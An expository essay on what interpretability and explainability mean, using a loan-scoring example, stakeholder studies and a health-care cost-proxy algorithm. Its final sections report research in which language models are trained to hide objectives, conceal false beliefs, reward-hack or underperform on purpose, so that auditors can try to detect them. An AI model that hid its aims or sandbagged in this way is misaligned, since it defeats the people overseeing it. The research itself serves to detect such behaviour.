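Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple numerical units, with connection strengths learned during training. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to the researcher Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output. Olah's group wanted to know what the network does with the pixels. Its members later compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

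In one example from this research, a language model is given the letters ABABA and predicts B. Researchers attributed the prediction to attention heads, the components through which a model uses earlier parts of a text. Some heads locate a previous A, and others identify the letter that came after it. This explanation describes a step in the model's own computation, which a list of influential letters would not do.

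Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense means finding the causal mechanisms that turn a network's input into its output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural senses cover either the work of one community of researchers or all interpretability research on AI. Someone who claims to have "done mechanistic interpretability" on a system may therefore not have found any causal mechanisms.

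The strictest version comes from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to the summary in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid explanation must concern the network rather than the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, follow a continuous causal chain, and make predictions that tests could refute. The restriction to the network matters for the workshop's definition because it excludes other facts about the system, such as a lender's reasons for making five-year loans. Even complete success in this field would therefore leave stakeholders with much to learn.

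Mechanistic interpretability studies a system's mechanism, which both Broniatowski and NIST assign to explainability. The word "interpretability" suits its audience better, since the researchers want to turn a network's numbers into something a human can follow, although that human is normally another researcher. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls it a more demanding conception than one that only requires an explanation to satisfy an observer. A mechanistic explanation is also hard to complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a component that retrieves facts about Paris. Researchers may identify the component correctly and still not know whether it is sufficient for the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that produce it together.

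### The loan model under each usage

Neither version of the loan model is a neural network, so the mechanistic entries in this table extend the idea to simpler systems.

| Usage | The printed formula | The 500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose against mechanism (Broniatowski) | Explainable to anyone who can do the sum; interpretable if the applicant also knows what the score means for their choices | Explainable to a specialist; interpretable if the lender can put the meaning of the result simply |
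| Readable model against later account (Rudin) | Interpretable | Not interpretable; a second model can imitate it imperfectly |
| Synonyms (Miller) | Interpretable and explainable to a person who understands why the score fell short | Both or neither, depending on whether the person can understand the cause |
| Mechanistic | The formula is already its own mechanism | The trees are open to study, but somebody must find a causal account short enough to follow |

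The sharpest disagreement is between Broniatowski and Rudin. If a lender uses the formula and sends an applicant a letter containing only the weights and "60 − 36 + 6 = 30; required score 40", the model is interpretable in Rudin's usage. In Broniatowski's usage, the applicant has an explanation but may not have an interpretation unless they know enough about credit to see what the figures mean for them.

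In the other letter, the lender uses the trees and writes: "You have been borrowing for only six months, and people with such short records have often missed early payments. Another two years of regular payments would probably be enough." Broniatowski could call this output interpretable because it relates the result to the purpose of lending and tells the applicant what to do. Rudin would want to know how the lender determined that the short record was the reason. If an employee guessed the reason, or took it from a model that imitates the trees, the applicant could spend two years following bad advice.

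Under Miller's usage, we cannot judge either letter until we know who received it and what they understood. This looks evasive in a table, but it is quite close to the workshop's definition, which also cannot be applied to a model without considering a reader.

### The case for a real distinction

The argument for distinguishing "interpretability" from "explainability" starts from the premise that people ask different questions about an output. An engineer asks how the decision trees reached a refusal, while an applicant asks what the refusal means and what to do about it. This premise is fairly secure, since Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?" shows that the same ambiguity exists outside computing, and Miller accepts the ambiguity even though he rejects using separate words.

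The argument also requires that one question can be answered without answering the other. To show this in one direction, suppose the lender prints the application's whole route through the 500 trees. If the route passes through eight questions in each tree, the applicant receives 4,000 questions with their answers, followed by a count of 290 votes to refuse and 210 to approve. The printout is accurate and contains everything that determines the result. A technician could search it for an incorrectly entered debt, but an applicant or a loan officer could not turn it into a reason. It can be an explanation in Broniatowski's usage, but in Miller's the decision is not explainable to the applicant, because the applicant still doesn't understand its cause.

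An account can also be meaningful to the applicant but misstate the mechanism. The trees use income, debt and months of credit history, not age. Young people tend to have short credit histories, though, so an analyst could build an imitation that uses age and income and reproduces nearly all the trees' decisions. The lender could then write, "We refused your application because you are 22." The applicant would understand this and might wait a few years without borrowing, only to be refused again because their credit history is still short.

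Broniatowski's definition requires an explanation to describe the mechanism accurately, but an interpretation only has to relate the output to the system's purpose and the user's values. The definition does not expressly exclude the sentence about age, which is simple, draws on what the applicant knows, and leads to a decision. A usable definition of interpretability has to exclude it, because somebody who believes a false reason does not understand why the lender refused them.

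Fuzzy-trace theory adds the premise that people hold the two answers in separate mental representations and mostly use the gist to decide. Broniatowski cites research on medical decisions, legal judgments and the reading of stories, but describes the data supporting the distinction for machine learning as preliminary. One experiment on model transparency is consistent with the premise. A model with only a few inputs did not help people make more accurate predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes, because it gave them too much to attend to. The argument does not depend on this premise, since the 4,000 answers and the letter about age would be different failures even if people stored both in the same way.

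A lender can therefore describe a system's mechanism without giving its meaning, or the reverse, so anyone who wants both has to ask for both. The difference is real, but calling the first "explainability" and the second "interpretability" is a convention. Most of the experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used the words roughly the other way round, and they were not mistaken about how systems work.

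### The objection that interpretability is several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that writers often call their models interpretable without defining the word. If the word refers to several properties, the question of how interpretability differs from explainability may have no answer.

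Lipton divides the properties of interpretable models into transparency, or how a model works, and post hoc explanations, or what else people can learn from it. Transparency here means more than the availability of information, and it has three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes intuitive sense. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning method, which has it if, for example, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

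Even a model as small as the loan formula can have one of these properties without the other. If the lender renames income, debt and credit history "factor A", "factor B" and "factor C", the applicant can still do the sum, so the formula remains simulatable, but it is no longer decomposable. If the lender instead keeps the plain names but uses 300 inputs, each part makes sense, but nobody can hold the whole formula in mind.

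Lipton concludes that linear models such as the loan formula are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. A linear model may need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a network that works on raw data, and those inputs may be less meaningful. Its weights can also mislead, even when they are clearly named. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Post hoc explanations can be plausible but false, especially if somebody adjusts them until users are satisfied. Lipton points out that people give such explanations too, for instance when a college attributes its admissions to "leadership", which disguises discrimination.

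Much of this must be right, but the workshop's definition can accommodate it, because it specifies a stakeholder and several things for that stakeholder to understand, rather than treating interpretability as a single quality of a model. Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability "fix a specific definition", and a claim such as "the applicant can understand why the lender refused this loan" is specific enough to test. Lipton's properties then meet different needs. An applicant who wants to check the sum needs simulatability. A loan officer who wonders whether a car loan counts as debt needs decomposability. Algorithmic transparency helps an auditor who wants to know whether refitting the model to the same records would change who gets a loan.

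This definition makes interpretability depend on the person and the question, so there may be no overall ranking of two systems. The formula is much more interpretable than the trees for the applicant but only slightly more for the auditor, and the workshop gave no rule for combining these differences. The definition therefore doesn't give buyers a single interpretability score for each product, though Lipton's analysis suggests that such a score would have hidden the differences anyway.

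### The line that fits the workshop's definition

Of these usages, Broniatowski's is closest to the workshop's definition, since both consider the system's purpose and depend on who is asking. But it can't be used unchanged, because the workshop wanted stakeholders to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, including the mechanism, which Broniatowski assigns to explanation. An applicant who knows only that the refusal means "borrow less and try again" has a useful gist but doesn't understand why they were refused.

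Zhong solves this with a small change, defining interpretability as the extent to which an observer can make sense of something, whether an event, a model or somebody else's account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate such an account. This distinction comes from research on how organisations share knowledge, which separates "sense-giving" from "sense-reading". An earlier survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), proposed a similar distinction, in which explainability provides insights to an audience that needs them and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience knows.

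Explainability concerns the account a lender gives of a system, while interpretability concerns what an applicant understands about it. Both can cover the system's mechanism and its purpose. If the lender gives an excellent account that the applicant fails to understand, the system is explainable but not interpretable to that applicant. Another applicant may understand the system from its printed formula and need no further explanation.

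Zhong's definitions have the same gap as Broniatowski's, because an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a false account. Rudin's requirement that explanations be faithful closes this gap, even if one rejects her conclusion that only a readable model will do. The strict form of mechanistic interpretability adds a way to check an explanation by testing predictions that could fail. If the letter about age were correct, the trees would approve an older applicant with the same income, debt and credit history. The lender could test this by resubmitting the application with the age changed to 40, and the decision would stay the same because the trees have no entry for age.

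Miller's view that the two words are synonyms remains a useful warning against relying on either. When the lender buys its next scoring system, it could leave both words out of the contract and set two requirements instead. A refused applicant must be able to name the facts that led to the refusal and one change that would reverse it, and the system must approve the loan when the lender resubmits the application with that change.

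## Stakeholders and what they expect

Stakeholders need to understand different things about a lender's score. A contract with those two requirements would protect the refused applicant, but it would do little for an auditor who wants to know whether approved borrowers repay over five years, or for earlier borrowers whose records the lender used to fit the score.

### Six roles around one system

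Tomsett and colleagues sort people and organisations by their relation to a system. Their six roles fit the lender as follows.

| Role | At the lender | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who own or build the system | The analysts who fitted the formula, and the company that owns it | How to improve its performance |
| Operators, who enter data and receive the output | The loan officer | Whether they have entered the right data, and what to pass on |
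| Executors, who make the decision | The managers who set the cut-off | Whether their decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender decided as it did, and how to challenge or change the result |
| Data-subjects, whose records trained the system | Earlier borrowers | How their data affects decisions about other people |
| Examiners | The auditor or regulator | Whether the system's past and likely future outputs are acceptable |

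One person can have several roles. A loan officer who once borrowed from the lender is both an operator and a data-subject.

The model is most useful for identifying people a lender would otherwise forget. Earlier borrowers never see the system's outputs, so an explanation of somebody else's refusal doesn't help them. But they might want to know what would happen if they asked the lender to delete their record. The formula's weights would stay at 2, −3 and 1 until the lender fitted it again, whereas a system that looks up the most similar past borrowers each time would change at once. Examiners investigating a refusal from last year need the explanation that the applicant received then, so the lender must have stored it or be able to reproduce it exactly.

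### The objection to roles

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that classifying people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. A doctor uses a diagnostic system's output to choose a treatment, and the patient uses it to decide whether to accept that treatment. Both are therefore executors, but they need very different explanations. Roles also look fixed, although people's needs change as they get used to a system.

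Other researchers rank people from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues also reject this approach because it leaves out what people learn from experience. For example, a loan applicant whom three lenders have refused may know a lot about how lenders treat people with irregular pay without knowing anything about machine learning.

One framework describes stakeholders' knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory learned through study), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu" (the physical and social surroundings). Needs have three levels. The top level contains two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The second contains seven objectives, such as contesting a decision or finding out how a company uses one's data, and the third contains five tasks, such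 as checking whether a single prediction is reliable. A loan officer might do this check before acting on a refusal, and a lawyer might do it before challenging the refusal.

Suresh and colleagues use a loan system to show why the milieu matters. An explanation based on the model would give the applicant's points, and one based on the data might add that the lender had few past borrowers from the applicant's district. They would call both incomplete without social background such as redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. That is a lot to include in a refusal letter, but an auditor who didn't know about redlining could easily miss what the data meant.

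When applied to 58 papers about interpretability tools and their users, the framework consistently described the people involved. This shows that its vocabulary is broad enough, but not that using it leads to better explanations. The framework is also unwieldy, because combining its nine pairings of knowledge and context with seven objectives gives 63 cases, even before considering tasks. A lender would probably do best to list the people it must serve by role, then ask what each of them knows and is trying to do.

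### Three senses of "expectation"

The workshop's definition includes whether a system works as stakeholders expect, but to "expect" something can mean to predict it, to want it, or to be entitled to it. A loan applicant may predict a refusal, want the lender to consider their steady job, and be entitled to reasons if refused. People predict what a system will do from their picture of it, which researchers call a mental model.

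A lender can meet any one of these expectations and fail the other two:

- **Prediction only.** An applicant gets the formula from a friend at the lender, works out a score of 30 and correctly predicts a refusal. They still wanted the loan. The letter gives no reasons and mentions no right to ask for them, which US credit law does not allow.
- **Want only.** A clerk enters the same applicant's debt as 2 instead of 12, so the score is 60 − 6 + 6 = 60 and the lender approves the loan. The applicant is pleased, but had predicted the opposite. The lender then ignores their request to see the personal data it holds, to which the GDPR entitles them.
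- **Entitlement only.** Another applicant thinks a steady job counts, so they predict approval and want it. The lender refuses, then promptly sends an accurate and readable explanation of how it reached the decision.

The workshop did not specify which sense of "expect" it meant. When a person's prediction fails, their mental model is usually wrong, although in the clerk's case the fault was in the data. When a person doesn't get what they want or are entitled to, their complaint is about the lender or its system.

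Entitlements to an explanation can also be vague. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask experts what the GDPR requires of explanations. The experts considered whether a person could understand the decision from the explanation alone, whether the provider meant to clarify or confuse, and whether the explanation helped the person exercise their rights. On the last point, a list of weights might be enough for an applicant who wants to check the sum but not for one who wants to contest the rule.

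### What practitioners and affected people ask

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning at 20 companies, for an average of 52 minutes each. Much of what the interviewees called interpretability involved comparing mental models, often those of several people at once. One data scientist tried to find out each client's "superstition", a belief that some factor always matters. Most of these beliefs were true and some were folk wisdom. When a model contradicts such a belief, someone has to work out which is wrong, and another interviewee said she lacked good tools for this.

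Her team partly solved this by turning people's expectations into guarantees. For a model that used academic results, they could promise that a higher grade or test score would never count against anyone. In the loan formula, more debt always lowers the score, but the lender would have to build that guarantee into the 500 trees.

Bank staff who deal with customers wanted explanations that would help them turn refusals into approvals. One interviewee said that sales representatives were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was. But Hong and colleagues did not interview refused customers, and 17 of their 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so their account of the customers' side is second-hand.

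In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) consulted 24 affected people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The others considered a wristband that detects falls. Participants questioned a researcher for two 15-minute periods, and in the second they also had a list of questions that AI developers and designers tend to ask. They then voted on whether to adopt the system.

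| Subject of the questions | Number |
|---|---|
| How the system works, including its inputs, errors and limits | 187 |
| How people would use it | 89 |
| Why and how an institution would introduce it | 69 |
| The data | 43 |

The first figure overstates people's unprompted curiosity about the mechanism, because many asked those questions only after seeing the list. Without prompting, they often asked about things that a typical explanation of a model leaves out. Eighteen questions were about the intention behind the system. People who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how to operate the system. Eleven of the 12 participants voted for the wristband. Five voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it, and one declined to vote.

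These results support the workshop's decision to include a system's objective and purpose as well as the reasons for its behaviour. One counsellor asked what the algorithm's "regional labour market" input meant. The counsellor called the input discriminatory after learning that it also stood in for where a person lived, which an accurate statement of its weight would not have revealed.

After hearing the answers, nine participants became more confident in their decision, but only four rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," one job-seeker said. This person may well have understood more than before, because they had discovered what they didn't know. Another participant justified a high rating by mentioning television programmes about AI. The study had only 24 participants and didn't test what they had learned, so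 it is better evidence about their questions than about their understanding.

Newer studies have mostly compared kinds of explanation, and people differ in which kinds they prefer. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants preferred complete explanations because these gave them the whole picture. Others preferred contrastive explanations, which state why one outcome occurred instead of another, because they were short and identified the main problem. Some favoured explanations that seemed plausible, possibly because these matched their existing beliefs.

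*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes a study in which people saw 32 loan decisions, each with two pieces of feedback, and chose the one more useful to the customer. A semi-factual states a change that would have made no difference, such as "Even with a debt of 9,000 euros, we would have refused you". This example is true of the formula because the score would be 39. The paper reports that people preferred elaborated semi-factuals. However, they were choosing for imaginary customers, and people may prefer an explanation they don't understand.

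In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan approval, users understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the input features (p = 0.015). The participants were judging applications, as a loan officer would. A refused applicant might get more out of a counterfactual such as "with a debt of 8,000 euros we would have approved", since they have only one case to think about and a reason to care about it.

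### How explanations satisfy people's wishes

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, propose a model of how explanations help satisfy stakeholders' "desiderata", their term for interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. In this model, an explanation method provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects how far the system satisfies the person's desiderata. Context can change both how much the information helps the person understand and how much that understanding affects their satisfaction. For example, a letter explaining a loan decision may be clear to an applicant reading it at home but useless to a loan officer with customers waiting.

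They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a wish. If an applicant wants a fair system, the wish is substantially satisfied when the system is fair, and epistemically satisfied when the applicant can tell whether it is. Suppose the applicant thinks it is unfair to penalise first-time borrowers. They can see from the printed formula that it does this, so their wish is satisfied epistemically but not substantially. The lender could satisfy it substantially only by changing the formula.

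Understanding a system can work against what a stakeholder wants. A person who learns where a system fails may trust it less, and would be right to. Langer and colleagues cite one of Langer's earlier experiments, in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. Some wishes are unjustified. A candidate may want to know exactly why they scored badly on a recruitment test, although the answer could help later candidates cheat. In such cases, Langer and colleagues would use moral and legal argument to decide whether people are entitled to what they want.

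Their review covers more than 100 publications that recommend explanations as a way to satisfy a desideratum, and most assert the connection without testing it. A recent test, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), seems to support the account. Its 128 participants saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. They rated their understanding and trust higher with the text. The average gains were small to moderate, at 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes. The researchers hypothesized that the text raised trust by increasing understanding.

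But they measured perceived understanding. If trust rises because people feel that they understand, it could rise just as much after a fluent explanation that is wrong. Some of Hong's interviewees suggested that the mere presence of an explanation reassured people because it looked like due diligence. So Langer and colleagues are right that stakeholders need understanding to satisfy an epistemic wish, such as being able to judge a system's fairness, but people can trust and accept a system without understanding it.

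### When a wrong picture predicts correctly

Suppose the loan officer has never seen the formula and believes that the lender refuses anyone whose debt is more than a third of their income. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 is over that limit, so the officer correctly predicts a refusal. The next customer has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 24 months of credit history. The officer predicts approval, and the score is 80 − 30 + 24 = 74. After a few months of such predictions, the officer would naturally feel that they understand the system.

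The refused applicant asks for advice, and the officer suggests reducing the debt to 10, a third of their income. The applicant does so and reapplies at once. The new score is 60 − 30 + 6 = 36, and the lender refuses them again. The officer had correctly predicted the original decision, but the advice failed because the prediction was based on a wrong understanding of how the system works.

Under the workshop's definition, the officer does not understand why the system behaves as it does, however often it does what they expect. Ordinary cases can't expose the mistake if the officer's rule and the formula agree on them. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 36 months of credit history would expose it, because the officer's rule predicts a refusal but the score is 60.

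People have little reason to look for such cases while decisions match their expectations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which moderately detailed explanations raised trust when a decision violated users' expectations but had little effect when it matched them. Langer and colleagues cite a similar result for perceived fairness. An explanation sent with every decision may therefore help the officer least when the rule they rely on is wrong but has worked so far.

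### Misplaced confidence in explanations

Professional training does not reliably prevent this kind of error. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used one of two common tools. One tool builds a generalised additive model, which, like the loan formula, adds up a separate contribution from each input. Each contribution can follow a curve rather than being a fixed multiple of the input. The other tool, SHAP, assigns each input a share of a more complex model's prediction.

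Kaur and colleagues asked eleven data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four participants showed any suspicion about this. One participant looked at the chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues the researchers had prepared, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

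The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were no less willing to put the model into use. Only about a third of all participants were neutral or negative about using it.

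Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score on the axis meant in charts explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. This is a strict test, since someone might rank the inputs correctly without being able to define the score. People who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), and those with more experience were more reluctant to use the model. Participants also did better with the additive model than with SHAP, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models.

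Psychologists call one source of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Chromik and colleagues that found the same with AI. After seeing explanations, users felt they understood a system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

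*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) points to a more specific cause, that people misread explanations when they struggle to notice what is missing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) presents a quiz designed around this problem. Participants see a chart of what affected an applicant's credit score and judge whether it gives them enough information to answer questions about the result.

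The refused loan applicant could be given the same quiz. A chart with +60 for income, −36 for debt and +6 for credit history does not show how the lender calculates those points. If asked whether a debt of 8 would have been low enough, an applicant who has only the chart should answer that they can't tell.

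## Understanding a system's objective

A chart of an applicant's points also doesn't show what the lender fitted the score to predict. Under the workshop's definition, stakeholders should understand a system's objective, but "objective" has at least four meanings, and someone who knows the objective in one sense can still be badly wrong about it in the others.

### Four things called the objective

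A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its total error, which is defined by a formula called the objective function. The lender's function compares the prediction for each earlier borrower with what that borrower did, then adds up the mistakes. The lender's analysts can make some mistakes count for more. If approving someone who misses payments counted as five mistakes and refusing a reliable payer counted as one, the same records would produce a stricter score.

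The formula has to compare the predictions with something in the records. The lender uses missed payments in the first year, because seeing who repaid in full would take five years. Data scientists call the quantity a model learns to predict its label or target, and call it a proxy if it stands in for something harder to measure. When the lender states its score's objective, it names this proxy.

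The trained system may in effect pursue a different objective. Take an applicant with no income, no debt and 40 months of credit history. The score is 0 − 0 + 40 = 40, so the lender approves the loan, although this person would probably miss the first payment. If the lender had never lent to anyone without an income, its records contained no case that could have corrected the weights. The formula selects people with a high total of three quantities, which was a good guide to who paid on time among earlier borrowers.

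Finally, the people who deploy the system have a purpose, which at the lender is to make five-year loans that borrowers repay in full.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this phrase. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the guidelines treat objectives as internal to the system and its intended purpose as external. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, while other people may have to deduce implicit ones from the system's behaviour. Another law firm's summary, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, gives optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective. This scheme separates the training formula,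 the effective aim and the purpose fairly well. A stand-in for the purpose is easier to overlook, because a developer can state it openly and still describe it as the purpose.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

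The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Unlike most outsiders who study commercial algorithms, they had the inputs, the scores, the objective function and data on the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

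Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

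The algorithm used insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how much care they needed. Possible reasons for the lower costs include poor transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination, and low trust in a health system that had mistreated Black patients.

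An auditor with only the scoring code would have struggled to find this. The code computes a score from insurance claims, and race is not an input. Giving weight to past spending looks reasonable in a programme for very sick people. As with the loan formula, the code may not record what the developers trained it to predict. Someone who knows that the target is cost can ask which patients cost less than others who are equally sick.

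Knowing that the algorithm predicted cost was not enough to show that cost and need differed. The researchers also needed diagnoses and laboratory results. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was known in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms. The choice was also defensible, since one aim of the programmes was to reduce costs.

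Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in their target. For each one, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
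| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it was still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which sorted patients by their actual health instead of a prediction. All three targets would have seemed reasonable, and the algorithms performed similarly on ordinary measures of accuracy.

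Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised their share to 26.9%. A doctor who took the score as a measure of need would have had little reason to override it.

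The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the existing data and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. More recently, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting such a target early. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough for the method to determine which of the three targets in the table would minimise the bias.

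### When a system's aims are worth describing

People might say that the health-care algorithm "wanted" to find expensive patients. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) examines when such descriptions are justified, using the example of a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move.

Dennett described three stances a person could take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the person would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless for a whole game. It is useful mainly for predicting breakdowns, such as when the computer is not plugged in. From the design stance, the person would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works. From the intentional stance, they would ascribe goals and information to the computer, then work out the most rational move. Dennett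 thought the intentional stance was a human player's best hope against the strongest programs of the time, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think that the system's design is optimal for the goal and prediction from the other stances is impractical. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so a person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett does not require the computer to really have desires. He also calls predictions from the intentional stance precarious, because they fail wherever the design is not optimal.

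The loan formula meets neither condition. Anyone can calculate the score, so there is no need to guess at the formula's aims. The guess would also sometimes be wrong, because we would expect a rational judge of who will pay on time to turn down the applicant with no income, and the formula doesn't. The 500 trees are much harder to follow, so it may be useful to describe them as trying to avoid people who miss early payments, though that description is likely to fail for applicants unlike anyone in the lender's records.

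In research on explanations, Schmude and colleagues use "intentional stance" differently, applying it to questions about the human aims behind a system. In this sense, an alarm clock buzzes because its owner wants enough time before work. Dennett's stance instead treats the machine itself as if it had goals. Someone who asks what a loan system "is trying to do" could mean either the aims of the people behind it or the goals attributed to the system itself.

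### Aims that nobody wrote down

Dennett's conditions matter more for large AI models. Developers specify a training formula, such as one that scores how well a language model predicts the next word, but they don't specify what goals the trained model will pursue when used as an agent. They also cannot determine those goals by inspecting the model's billions of parameters.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that there is "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to such agents. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a map of a small maze and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17%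 of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts, although an agent indifferent to keys would presumably choose each route about half the time. The agent reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

So the instruction "reach the goal" does not fully describe what the agent in effect pursued. It is less clear what would describe it better. The agent might favour keys for their own sake, or might have mistakenly treated the key as something it would need, since the instructions explained what keys and doors were. These two explanations predict different behaviour if somebody tells the agent that no maze contains a door.

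### Audits for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether people are able to discover a model's aims through an auditing game, in which they train an aim into a model and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to conceal these beliefs.

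*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which four teams searched for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways that the designers of the scoring did not intend. The paper contrasts this result with another 2025 game, in which auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed when they could study only the models' inputs and outputs.

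Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and researchers can't rerun a game with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of discouraging the model from confessing.

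The agent questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. Another AI model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a separate AI model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that read the models' internals helped in some cases, but none did as well.

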